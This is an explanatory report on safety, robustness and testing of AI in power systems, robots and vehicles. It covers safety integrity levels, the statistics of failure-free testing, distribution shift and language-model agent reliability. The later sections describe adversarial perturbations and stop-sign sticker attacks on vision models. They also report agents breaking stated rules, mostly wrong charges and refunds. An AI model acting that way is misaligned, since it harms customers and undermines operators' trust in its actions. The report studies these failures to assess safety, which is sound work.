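# Safety and robustness as conditions for using AI in power systems, robots and other safety-critical settings

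## What counts as safe and robust in a safety-critical system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury, serious damage or the loss of an essential service. Examples include power grids, aircraft controls, railway signals, hospital ventilators and industrial robots. Engineers build these systems to explicit limits on risk, and in some industries they have done so very well. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), someone who took a commercial jet flight every day at the 2022 accident rate would fly for roughly 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

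Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering safety-critical systems, mostly as machine learning. Machine-learning software learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. It forecasts electricity demand, finds pedestrians in camera images and flies racing drones. Judging whether it is fit for safety-critical work requires a definition of safety precise enough to tell when a system fails to meet it.

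### Safety as a threshold on risk

The National Academies committee adapted its terms from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards. Harm means injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so a reactor meltdown (very rare, catastrophic) and a car crash (frequent, usually moderate) can be compared on one scale. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given setting. A system is safe when its risk is below that level.

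No system has zero risk, so even a safe one may sometimes hurt people. A machine that has never hurt anyone may still be unsafe, because it can run for a short time without injuring anyone even if its risk is far above the limit.

The limit on acceptable risk also varies with the circumstances. Society accepts more risk from an aircraft on military duty than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers, and the Wright brothers accepted more than any airline could today. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle the limit between them, and the committee points out that they can set it so high that people die or so low that it blocks useful inventions. Some disagreements about AI are about where this limit should lie, and testing the machine will not resolve them.

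The size of the harm also depends on context. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, records that participants had no single concise definition of safety but agreed that it depends on the setting. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but more harmful in the home of someone who needs care. A fleet of automated vehicles with the same fault in their decision-making does more damage than one bad driver. Because every copy of a piece of software carries the same fault, a risk that people would accept from one vehicle may be unacceptable from a hundred thousand.

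### From a hazard to a safety function

Functional safety is the engineering discipline that keeps the risk from faults in electronic and software controls below the tolerable level. Its main standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEC's introduction to the standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade.

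Engineers start with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways the machine could cause harm. For the blade, they might conclude that the brake must engage before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must then stop within one second. Those two requirements describe the safety function, which is what the machine must do to prevent the injury. Engineers then use a risk assessment to determine how dependably the machine must perform that function. If the operator could lose a hand in a failure and lifts the cover many times a day, the interlock must be far more dependable than if the worst outcome were a bruise and the cleaning happened less than once a month. The IEC calls this dependability safety integrity.

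Functional safety covers only protection that works by responding to inputs. A sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor counts, but heat-resistant insulation does not, because it guards against the same danger without responding to anything. AI in a control loop is covered whenever safety depends on how it responds to sensor readings.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions on four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with its own permitted rate of dangerous failure. The National Academies committee gives traffic lights at a junction as a plausible case for SIL 1, the least demanding level, and an airliner's electronic flight controls as a case for SIL 4. To reach a higher level, engineers generally add redundant parts, test more rigorously and accept stricter limits on design and operation. IEC (2022), a later overview of the standard, gives the example of a hazard that would kill one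 person about every ten years without protection. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years, though the accident would be just as deadly. Whether 800 years is long enough depends on the tolerable risk, which engineers need to know before they choose a level.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the brake or valve. The accuracy of an image-recognition model is therefore not enough to determine the SIL of an emergency stop that relies on it. The requirements for a model also depend heavily on its role. If the model only schedules the machine's work, and a separate conventional interlock that it cannot disable guards the blade, the requirements are light. If the model decides when to brake, it is part of the safety function and must meet the full requirement.

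Early functional safety, in the 1970s, dealt mainly with random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. As systems grew more complex, engineers had to pay far more attention to systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design, software or maintenance and recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC's overview cites a study by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace-safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and machinery. The investigators traced 44 percent to the specification, 15 percent to design and implementation and 6 percent to installation and commissioning, so roughly two-thirds of the failures were present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small and the percentages are rough, but if conventional controls fail most often because of their specifications, weakness in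 specification would be a concern for a new technology too.

### Systems that work as designed and still fail

Functional safety in IEC 61508 concerns faults. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns the risks that remain when every part works as designed but the system meets a situation it can't handle, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

A fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 fits both descriptions. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) recounts the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. The board found that the system could not identify a truck crossing the car's path and that Tesla had not designed it to. It also found that the design let the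 driver disengage from driving for long periods, against Tesla's own guidance. Both problems were in the design, so a search for broken parts would have missed them.

Engineers limit this kind of risk by stating a system's operating domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. For a vehicle, these are the place, weather and speed; for a medical device, the patient group; and for a grid controller, the state of the network. Engineers then make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe within that domain. The car industry rates driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale set by the engineering body SAE International. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself inside a predefined domain, while a Level 5 vehicle would drive itself anywhere.

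The National Academies committee observes that a main reason for using machine learning in these systems is its flexibility in "open worlds", where nobody has mapped or modelled everything that may turn up. But an operating domain is hardest to specify in those same settings.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Reliability is a system's ability to do its specified job under stated conditions for a stated time. Robustness is how far inputs or conditions can depart from what was expected before performance becomes unacceptable. Resilience is the ability to limit damage and recover after something goes wrong.

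Consider a model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand so that a grid operator can decide which power stations to run. The model is reliable if it delivers a forecast every day and, on ordinary days, stays within its agreed margin of error. It is robust if the error remains acceptable in a heatwave hotter than any in its training data, or after a batch of weather stations has stopped reporting. Resilience belongs more to the grid around the model. If the forecast is badly wrong, a resilient grid has reserve plant to cover the shortfall, staff who notice and switch to another method, and procedures that restore supply quickly to anyone who has lost it. A model can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second, and the first is much the easier to observe, since most days are ordinary. (Grid engineers also call a whole network reliable when it keeps its customers supplied,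 which is a wider use of the word.)

None of these properties is the same as safety. Dobbe's chapter applies to AI the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a founder of system safety. The first lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. It isn't necessary because a switch on the blade guard that fails often, but always by cutting the power, still protects the operator's hand. It isn't sufficient because a switch that works perfectly is still dangerous if its specification is 50 mm where the hazard analysis called for 5 mm.

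Leveson also doubts that probabilities are the best way to understand risk. She defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions, and she wants designers to write constraints that keep the system out of such states. In practice this is closer to IEC 61508 than it sounds, since the 5 mm rule is such a constraint. The difference is that functional safety also sets a figure for how often the protection may fail. Nobody may know that figure for an AI system with little history, but engineers can write a constraint without it. They must still enforce the constraint, however, and how often the enforcement fails is again a question of probability.

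Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" more narrowly, to mean resistance to small changes in the input, such as a slight change to every pixel of an image. *Science of Safe AI* criticises much of this work for studying artificial threats, because the disturbances that vision systems meet in practice come from rain, fog and changes people make to the scene. Good results against pixel changes are therefore weak evidence of the broader robustness that safety requires.

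### The kinds of AI, and how much they may do

Four kinds of AI come up repeatedly in safety-critical settings. Forecasting models predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's demand or the date by which a generator will need repair. Image-recognition models learn from labelled pictures to find pedestrians, tumours or weeds. Reinforcement learning produces controllers through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The National Academies committee describes one such controller that flew a racing drone half a second faster than the Swiss champion, but lost easily to human champions after a small change to the track. Language-model agents plan and carry out actions through software tools.

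Some of these kinds operate closer to the machinery than others. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. The document covers the computers that run physical equipment. It places predictive models mostly in the layers that measure, control and supervise that equipment, and language models mostly in the business networks above them. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers, and the models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such equipment.

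How much an AI may do without a person matters as much as what kind of AI it is. Some systems only give advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes decision-support software that can give control-room staff recommendations in real time. Other systems act under supervision, as when a Level 2 car steers and brakes while the driver stays ready to take over. A Level 4 car acts unsupervised within its domain. The requirement rises with the AI's independence because people have fewer chances to catch an error before it reaches the equipment. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

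The requirement also applies to AI that only gives advice. The IEC counts decision-support tools as safety-related systems when wrong results affect safety, and operators who rely on an AI may miss a danger that it missed.

### Why trained models fit badly into this scheme

In conventional safety engineering, engineers can trace each requirement through the design to the tests. In the blade guard, the 5 mm limit traces to a particular switch and the one-second limit to a particular brake. For each limit, an inspector can find the part, the calculation behind it and the test that checked it.

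Suppose instead that the machine must stop when its camera shows a person stepping into its path. Nobody can write out what a person looks like in pixels, so developers use machine learning. They collect images, label the people in them and run an algorithm that adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the error on those images is small. No single parameter corresponds to the requirement, and an inspector would find the parameters very hard to interpret. The examples serve as an incomplete specification. If no image showed a person carrying a mattress, the examples don't specify what the model should do about one. Developers often cannot even say which conditions the examples cover because, as the National Academies committee notes, many projects use data collected for another purpose.

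The committee concludes that the many techniques against systematic software faults are generally incompatible with technologies that do not start from a specification. Many current standards do not directly address machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it.

Engineers make up for incomplete testing of ordinary software by reviewing a written specification and tracing it through the design, but a set of training images gives them no equivalent text to review. Ordinary software is not fully transparent either. IEC concedes that programmable electronic systems are usually too complex for anyone to determine every way they can fail or to test all their behaviour. The British incident study also shows how often written specifications are wrong, although a reader who finds an error in one can correct it there.

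Requirements are also harder to write and check for some kinds of AI than for others. Engineers can write exact requirements for quantities that instruments measure: a car must not exceed the speed limit, a small drone must not touch the ceiling, a line must not carry more than its rated current. They can check a trained controller's actions against these limits even when they cannot follow how it chose them. Image recognition is harder to check because no formula defines "there is a person here". General-purpose language models are the hardest because their training data covers almost every subject, which makes it hard to state the conditions in which they are supposed to work.

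## Can testing show that an AI is safe enough?

If inspectors cannot trace a safety requirement through a trained model, they can still run the model for a long time and count its failures. They don't need to know how the model works internally, so they can test it the same way they test a relay. But the amount of testing required for the stricter safety levels is a problem.

### The failure rates that each level allows

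IEC 61508 uses one of two measures for a safety function, depending on how often the function has to act. For functions that rarely act, such as an emergency shutdown, it uses the probability of a dangerous failure each time the function has to act (a "demand"). For functions that act continuously or very often, such as a controller that keeps a robot arm away from people, it uses dangerous failures per hour.

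| Level | Chance of dangerous failure per demand | Rate of dangerous failure in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | one in 1 million to one in 100,000 hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | one in 10 million to one in 1 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | one in 100 million to one in 10 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | one in 1 billion to one in 100 million hours |

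*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, a 2023 survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, compares the strict end of SIL 4, about one dangerous failure in 114,000 years, with the 99 percent accuracy considered excellent in general AI work. The gap is many orders of magnitude, although the two figures measure different things. A camera system that processes ten images a second and misreads 1 percent of them makes 360 errors an hour. Most of these may be harmless because the next image corrects them, but a few may persist long enough to hurt someone. Engineers therefore have to measure dangerous failures directly.

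### The rule of three

Suppose a safety function has the same unknown probability *p* of failing dangerously in every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p* after a clean run, statisticians look for the value at which so good a run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

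Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Completing 300 trials without a failure therefore supports the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the function fails less than once in 100 trials. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Here, 95 percent confidence means that if the function's failure rate were above the limit, at least 95 of 100 such tests would include a failure.

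The same argument applies to continuous operation, with hours in place of trials. The most lenient rate in the SIL 3 band is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Showing that a system meets this limit takes three times as many failure-free hours, or 30 million, which is about 3,400 years on one machine. A thousand machines running day and night would need almost three and a half years. If one of them failed dangerously during the test, the total would rise to about 47 million hours. These figures assume that engineers don't change the software during the test.

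In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) give the amount of failure-free operation needed for each safety integrity level (SIL). For continuous operation, it ranges from 300,000 hours for SIL 1 to 300 million for SIL 4. For functions that act on demand, it ranges from 30 demands to 30,000. A test rig that ran one shutdown every ten seconds would complete 30,000 in under four days, so testing is practical for some safety functions. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, makes the same point in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. However, much of what people want from AI is continuous control in settings where tests cannot run at ten times real-time speed.

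### Why the strictest limits are out of reach

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before it arose in machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so observing a single failure would typically take more than a million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that a test rarely used more than ten.

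Butler and Finelli then looked at two ways to reduce the amount of testing needed. The first is to extrapolate from the debugging record. The failure rate falls as programmers find and fix faults, and a "reliability growth model" fits a curve to that fall. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98 percent after the first fix to under 0.1 percent after the sixth. When Butler and Finelli extended the curve to the aircraft requirement, they found that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and that the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Estimates for the five other programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

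The other way is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of the program and the system goes with the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran each on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can reveal that versions tend to fail together when failures are frequent, but it cannot rule this out when they are rare. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show none.

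In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggested that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Trained models can also fail together because they share training data. Two image-recognition models trained on the same pictures have the same gaps in their examples, so a vote between them gives no protection in cases missing from those pictures.

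Littlewood and Strigini also derived the testing limit a second way, using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To give it an even chance of surviving another billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing. The two approaches define probability differently, but their results are within a factor of about ten of each other.

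Airliner builders evidently achieved very low failure rates, but nobody demonstrated those rates by testing beforehand. The certification guidance for airliner software set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could verify one with enough confidence. Certifiers relied instead on the quality of the development process, especially written requirements, reviews and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini thought this was an insufficient substitute for measured failure rates even with ordinary software, and it is weaker still for a trained model, which has no written specification to review.

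### How many miles would a driverless car need?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 US death rate for human driving, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

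A fleet that large would have some deaths, so they also calculated how far it must drive to estimate its death rate to within 20 percent. The estimate requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers is similarly difficult. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths and a fleet 20 percent safer in about 44. Chance alone could change the fleet's count by about 11, roughly the difference between the two.

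Less serious outcomes are much easier to measure because they are more common among human drivers, the basis for comparison. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the failure-free distance is about 4 million miles. A developer can drive that far, but a car that injures fewer people doesn't necessarily kill fewer.

For these numbers, Kalra and Paddock assumed a car that can drive anywhere, treated the human rate as known exactly, and included motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the average rate. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and so increase the miles required. Requiring only 50 percent confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, would reduce the first figure from 275 million miles to about 64 million. Even with these changes, proving safety by test-driving would be impractical for a small fleet.

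### Conditions that real tests rarely meet

All these totals are best cases, since they assume that the test resembles future use exactly. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has 100 million failure-free hours for it, more than three times the 30 million required. They would still reject the client's argument, because the calculation holds only if each kind of input is as frequent in the new application as in the old. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, which stops it doing its normal job. That combination never occurred in the recorded hours, but if the new application occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail.

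Hidden dependencies cause the same problem. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not use satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of operation with a good signal would not have revealed this dependency. A camera-based model has many more possible dependencies. Light, weather, clothing and the background of the picture may all affect its answer, and the developers may not know which of them do.

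The count must also include every failure. A brake's failure to engage is hard to dispute, but a pedestrian detector's failure to spot someone on an otherwise empty pavement may go unnoticed unless someone checks the images.

The trials must also be independent. If a thousand copies of the same model drive through one sunny city for an hour, they meet much the same conditions and share the same faults, so they don't provide a thousand separate hours of evidence. Ladkin and Littlewood add that the software must carry nothing over from one run to the next, or engineers must be able to treat it as if it didn't. A shutdown function that resets after each use meets this requirement, but a language-model agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks does not, because its next action depends on its history.

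A rare hazard can account for most of the total risk and still never occur during testing. Suppose a warehouse robot never recognises a person lying on the floor, and someone lies in its path once in 5 million hours. That blind spot causes two dangerous failures per 10 million hours, double the limit worked through above, yet a test of a million hours would have an 82 percent chance of ending without a failure. Such failures are even harder to see in an average score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had barely improved over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose. They left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent.

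Updates are perhaps the most awkward practical problem. The arithmetic applies to a single version, and every update creates a new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so only further failure-free running can show that a fix did no harm. Retraining can alter parameters throughout a model, which makes it harder to argue that changing one behaviour left the others unaffected. A manufacturer that updated its model monthly would need about 41,000 machines running continuously to collect 30 million hours on each version.

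### Getting by with fewer hours

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods. According to the engineering site GlobalSpec, their report suggests several, including simulators, accelerated testing and pilot studies. Simulation is the obvious choice because a computer can simulate years of operation overnight. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. Confidence then depends on whether the test equipment works and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. A simulator for a vision model must also reproduce what the camera would have seen and present each situation as often as it occurs in the real world. Even a billion simulated miles will leave out situations the simulator's designers never thought of, such as a person carrying a mattress.

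Accelerated testing stages dangerous situations directly instead of waiting for them to occur in normal operation. Suppose a person steps in front of a machine once in 10,000 hours, and the limit is again one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. The machine may then fail to stop in at most one in 1,000 such encounters. By the rule of three, 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would show this, instead of 30 million hours of operation. The method is sound as long as the engineers know how often the situation arises, stage it realistically and have listed every situation that matters. The last condition is the hardest to meet in an open environment, and if a hazard is missing from the list, the calculated risk will be too low.

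Bayesian methods offer another way to reduce testing, by letting engineers count what they knew beforehand. Suppose design reviews leave them 90 percent sure that a system has no dangerous faults, and they assume that a faulty system would fail on average once in a million hours. After a million failure-free hours, they can be 96 percent sure that it has no such faults. But if a faulty system would fail only once in 5 million hours, which is still twice the permitted rate, the same test raises their confidence to just 92 percent. The result depends on how confident they were at the start and how often they assumed a faulty system would fail.

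In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) considers this more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's approach, because no developer puts a car on the road without some prior reason to think it safe. He and his colleagues reworked the RAND problem this way and found that strong claims were still hard to prove. The prior reasons also need support, and in a talk the same year, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observed that the expensive analyses behind very low accident probabilities are often wrong. A good record with earlier products provides only limited support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula, if all ten previous projects succeeded, the eleventh has a 92 percent chance of success, far short of what a one-in-a-billion claim needs. Mathematical proof can strengthen the starting belief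 for properties that engineers can write down.

A large fleet can accumulate the required driving hours much faster. Derek Jones, replying on the same list, called the 400-year figure silly. He correctly calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked what could justify putting such a fleet on the road in the first place, whereas Jones's calculation assumed the cars were already there. Service records are valuable evidence about crash rates, but the public bears the risk while they accumulate, and they are evidence about a new version only to the extent that it behaves like the old one.

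Designers can also add separate protection so that the AI itself needs to be less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini reported that British nuclear guidelines never credited safety-critical software with better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so plants needed such protection as well. Separate protection makes an AI testable too. If a conventional interlock catches all but one in 1,000 of a controller's dangerous errors, the controller can make one such error every 10,000 hours and the pair will still meet the limit of one in 10 million hours. Testing the controller then takes 30,000 failure-free hours, or about four months with ten machines. The calculation again requires the interlock to fail independently of the AI. If both relied on the same camera, they might fail in the same situations.

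## Why do trained systems fail when conditions change?

Training and testing cover only the conditions they include. A model can do very well on its training examples and badly on slightly different ones, because ordinary training only minimizes the average error on those examples.

### Average error and worst-case error

Let *x* be an input, such as a camera image, *y* the correct answer, and *f*(*x*; *θ*) the answer from a model with adjustable parameters *θ*. A loss function *L* assigns each answer a penalty, which is larger for worse mistakes. Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the smallest average penalty over *n* examples:

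minimise over *θ*: (1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*)

A designer who cares about robustness could instead ask for good answers when something disturbs each input by an amount *δ*. The designer has to choose the set Δ of disturbances to guard against, such as every change of up to 2 percent in the brightness of any pixel. The objective becomes:

minimise over *θ*: (1/*n*) × Σ max over *δ* in Δ of *L*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *δ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*)

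The two objectives can rank the same models differently. Suppose model A misreads 1 percent of undisturbed images but 60 percent under the worst disturbance in the set, while model B misreads 3 percent and 10 percent. If every mistake carries the same penalty, A scores better on the average objective and B scores better on the worst-case objective. Even B has no protection against disturbances outside the set. Both objectives average over the examples, so a rare kind of image has little effect on either.

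A low average error rate says little about how often a model fails in rare situations. If a situation makes up a share *q* of the data and the model's error rate in it is *e*, those cases add *q* × *e* to the overall error rate *E*, so *e* can be at most *E*/*q*. Suppose a model has 1 percent overall error, and one image in 10,000 shows a person lying on the floor. *E*/*q* is then 100, which places no limit on *e* because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The model could miss every such person and add only 0.01 percentage points to its average error. If the same change to the model also reduced the error from ordinary images by 0.02 points, average error would fall, and training would favour the change. If the situation never appears in the training data, *q* is zero and training does not penalise mistakes in it.

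Developers normally check a model on examples kept out of training. This detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, but the held-out examples usually come from the same collection, so the check measures average performance on the same kind of data. Trained models often handle inputs unlike any in their training data, but the training objective doesn't guarantee it.

### Changed inputs and accidental cues

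Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can raise the error rate without any change in the model. If one image in 100 at a new site shows people lying on the floor, the same blind spot adds a percentage point to the error rate. Shift can also introduce inputs that were missing from the training data, as with the racing drone on its altered track. The National Academies committee notes similar results in car-racing games, and also notes that models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on images from another.

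Modern language-model agents cope well with some shifts. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They changed date formats, reordered data fields and renamed tool settings without altering the meaning. Every agent kept at least 91 percent of its accuracy on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test. However, the changes were fairly mild, and Rabanser and colleagues say the changes cover only part of what agents encounter in practice.

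A model may also rely on accidental cues, which are features that coincide with the right answer in the training data but have no necessary connection to it. Suppose 98 percent of the people in a warehouse's training images wear high-visibility vests. A model that detects vests instead of people will find 98 percent of them, so training does little to correct it, but it will miss a visitor in a dark coat. A model that recognises people but misses a random 2 percent would get the same average score.

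For language models, wording can act as such a cue. Rabanser and colleagues had another model rephrase each task in five ways that kept its meaning, much as one customer might ask to "cancel my subscription" and another to "end my plan". One agent's accuracy on the GAIA benchmark fell from 68.5 percent to about 53 percent, or 77 percent of its original level. Other agents kept between 66 and 100 percent of theirs. The test shows that the agents depend on wording, but it doesn't identify which words matter.

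### Small changes chosen to do harm

An attacker can search for the change to an input that most damages a system's answer. Such adversarial changes can be tiny, partly because small effects add up across many inputs. For very small changes, a typical image model's score behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If each number is nudged up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, but an attacker can choose nudges that all push the score the same way, so that their effects add in full. With weights of similar size, the chosen change moves the score about 390 times as far as a random change of the same magnitude, so testing with random noise is very unlikely to find it.

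The attack also works on physical objects. The National Academies committee describes a 2018 demonstration in which researchers placed stickers on stop signs and a vision model classified them as speed-limit signs. The demonstration is evidence that the weakness exists, but it doesn't measure how often the weakness would cause a crash. That also depends on whether an attacker has a motive and access, and the vehicle may have other sources of information, such as a map. Counting past failures wouldn't give the risk either, because attackers choose their inputs and can repeat whatever works.

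### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A model's errors would be easier to manage if it flagged unfamiliar inputs. Many image classifiers cannot, because they divide 100 percent of their confidence among a fixed set of categories that doesn't include "none of these". Confidence can even be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. A common type of two-category model converts an internal score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a score of 3 gives 95 percent. An input that is more extreme in the same direction might score 6, which gives 99.8 percent, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

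Rabanser and colleagues asked language-model agents after every task how confident they were that they had succeeded. The weakest agent on the GAIA benchmark completed 12.9 percent of the tasks, and its stated confidence differed from its success rate by an average of 62 percentage points. Recent models do much better on this measure, called calibration, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

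Good calibration is not enough to catch individual failures. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always reports 70 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet a supervisor could not tell from its reports which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured discrimination, or how often a successful task receives higher confidence than a failed one. Discrimination improved in recent models on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Separate detectors for unfamiliar inputs are meant to catch failures that confidence reports miss.

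### Errors that feed on themselves

When a model steers a robot, each action changes what the robot's camera sees next, whereas a model that labels photographs has no influence on which photograph comes next. A small steering error can bring the robot to a position absent from the model's training data, where another error is more likely and probably larger.

Suppose two controllers each make a mistake in one step out of 1,000 in familiar situations, and a job takes 100 steps. The first recovers at once from every mistake, so it averages 0.1 bad steps per job. The second averages about 5, because its first mistake takes it into an unfamiliar situation where every later step goes wrong. When errors are rare, the second controller's total grows roughly with the square of the job's length. A test that scores single steps on recorded data would give both controllers the same result.

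The results on reworded instructions fit this pattern. Most leading models lost very little accuracy on τ-bench, where an agent can take only a limited set of actions, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may run a different web search, so that later steps compound the first misunderstanding. They did not isolate that cause, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways.

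### How reliable are language-model agents?

The study groups twelve measures under four headings. Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take the same kinds of action, follow the same order and use similar resources. Robustness covers how well an agent handles tool faults, changed formats and reworded instructions. Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and a combined score for the two. Safety covers how often an agent breaks a stated rule and how serious those breaches are.

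Rabanser and colleagues measured outcome consistency by running every task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs at a task, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. Two agents with 80 percent accuracy can therefore have very different consistency scores. An agent that always completes the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, and engineers could restrict it to the tasks it completes. If an agent instead completes every task four times out of five, it scores 0.36, and restricting its tasks would not remove the failures.

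The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, taken from Princeton's *Agent* page for the model, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching entry in the GAIA results.

| Measure | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Same kinds of action across runs | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Same order of actions across runs | 0.53 | 0.82 |
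| Accuracy kept despite tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Share of cases with no rule broken | 0.99 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.5 performed no worse when Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults with a probability of 20 percent, but its outcomes were inconsistent across repeated runs. Outcome consistency was low for the whole group of models, even though the researchers set built-in randomness to zero wherever the developer allowed it. Agents generally chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Order can determine whether a machine is safe, since cutting the power may not protect an operator who has already opened the guard.

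On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 percent of cases, and the average breach had a severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The overall safety score is 1 minus the product of these two numbers, or 0.96, which makes the model look safer than the two numbers do separately. Across the models, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. Newer models broke far fewer rules, and serious breaches were rare.

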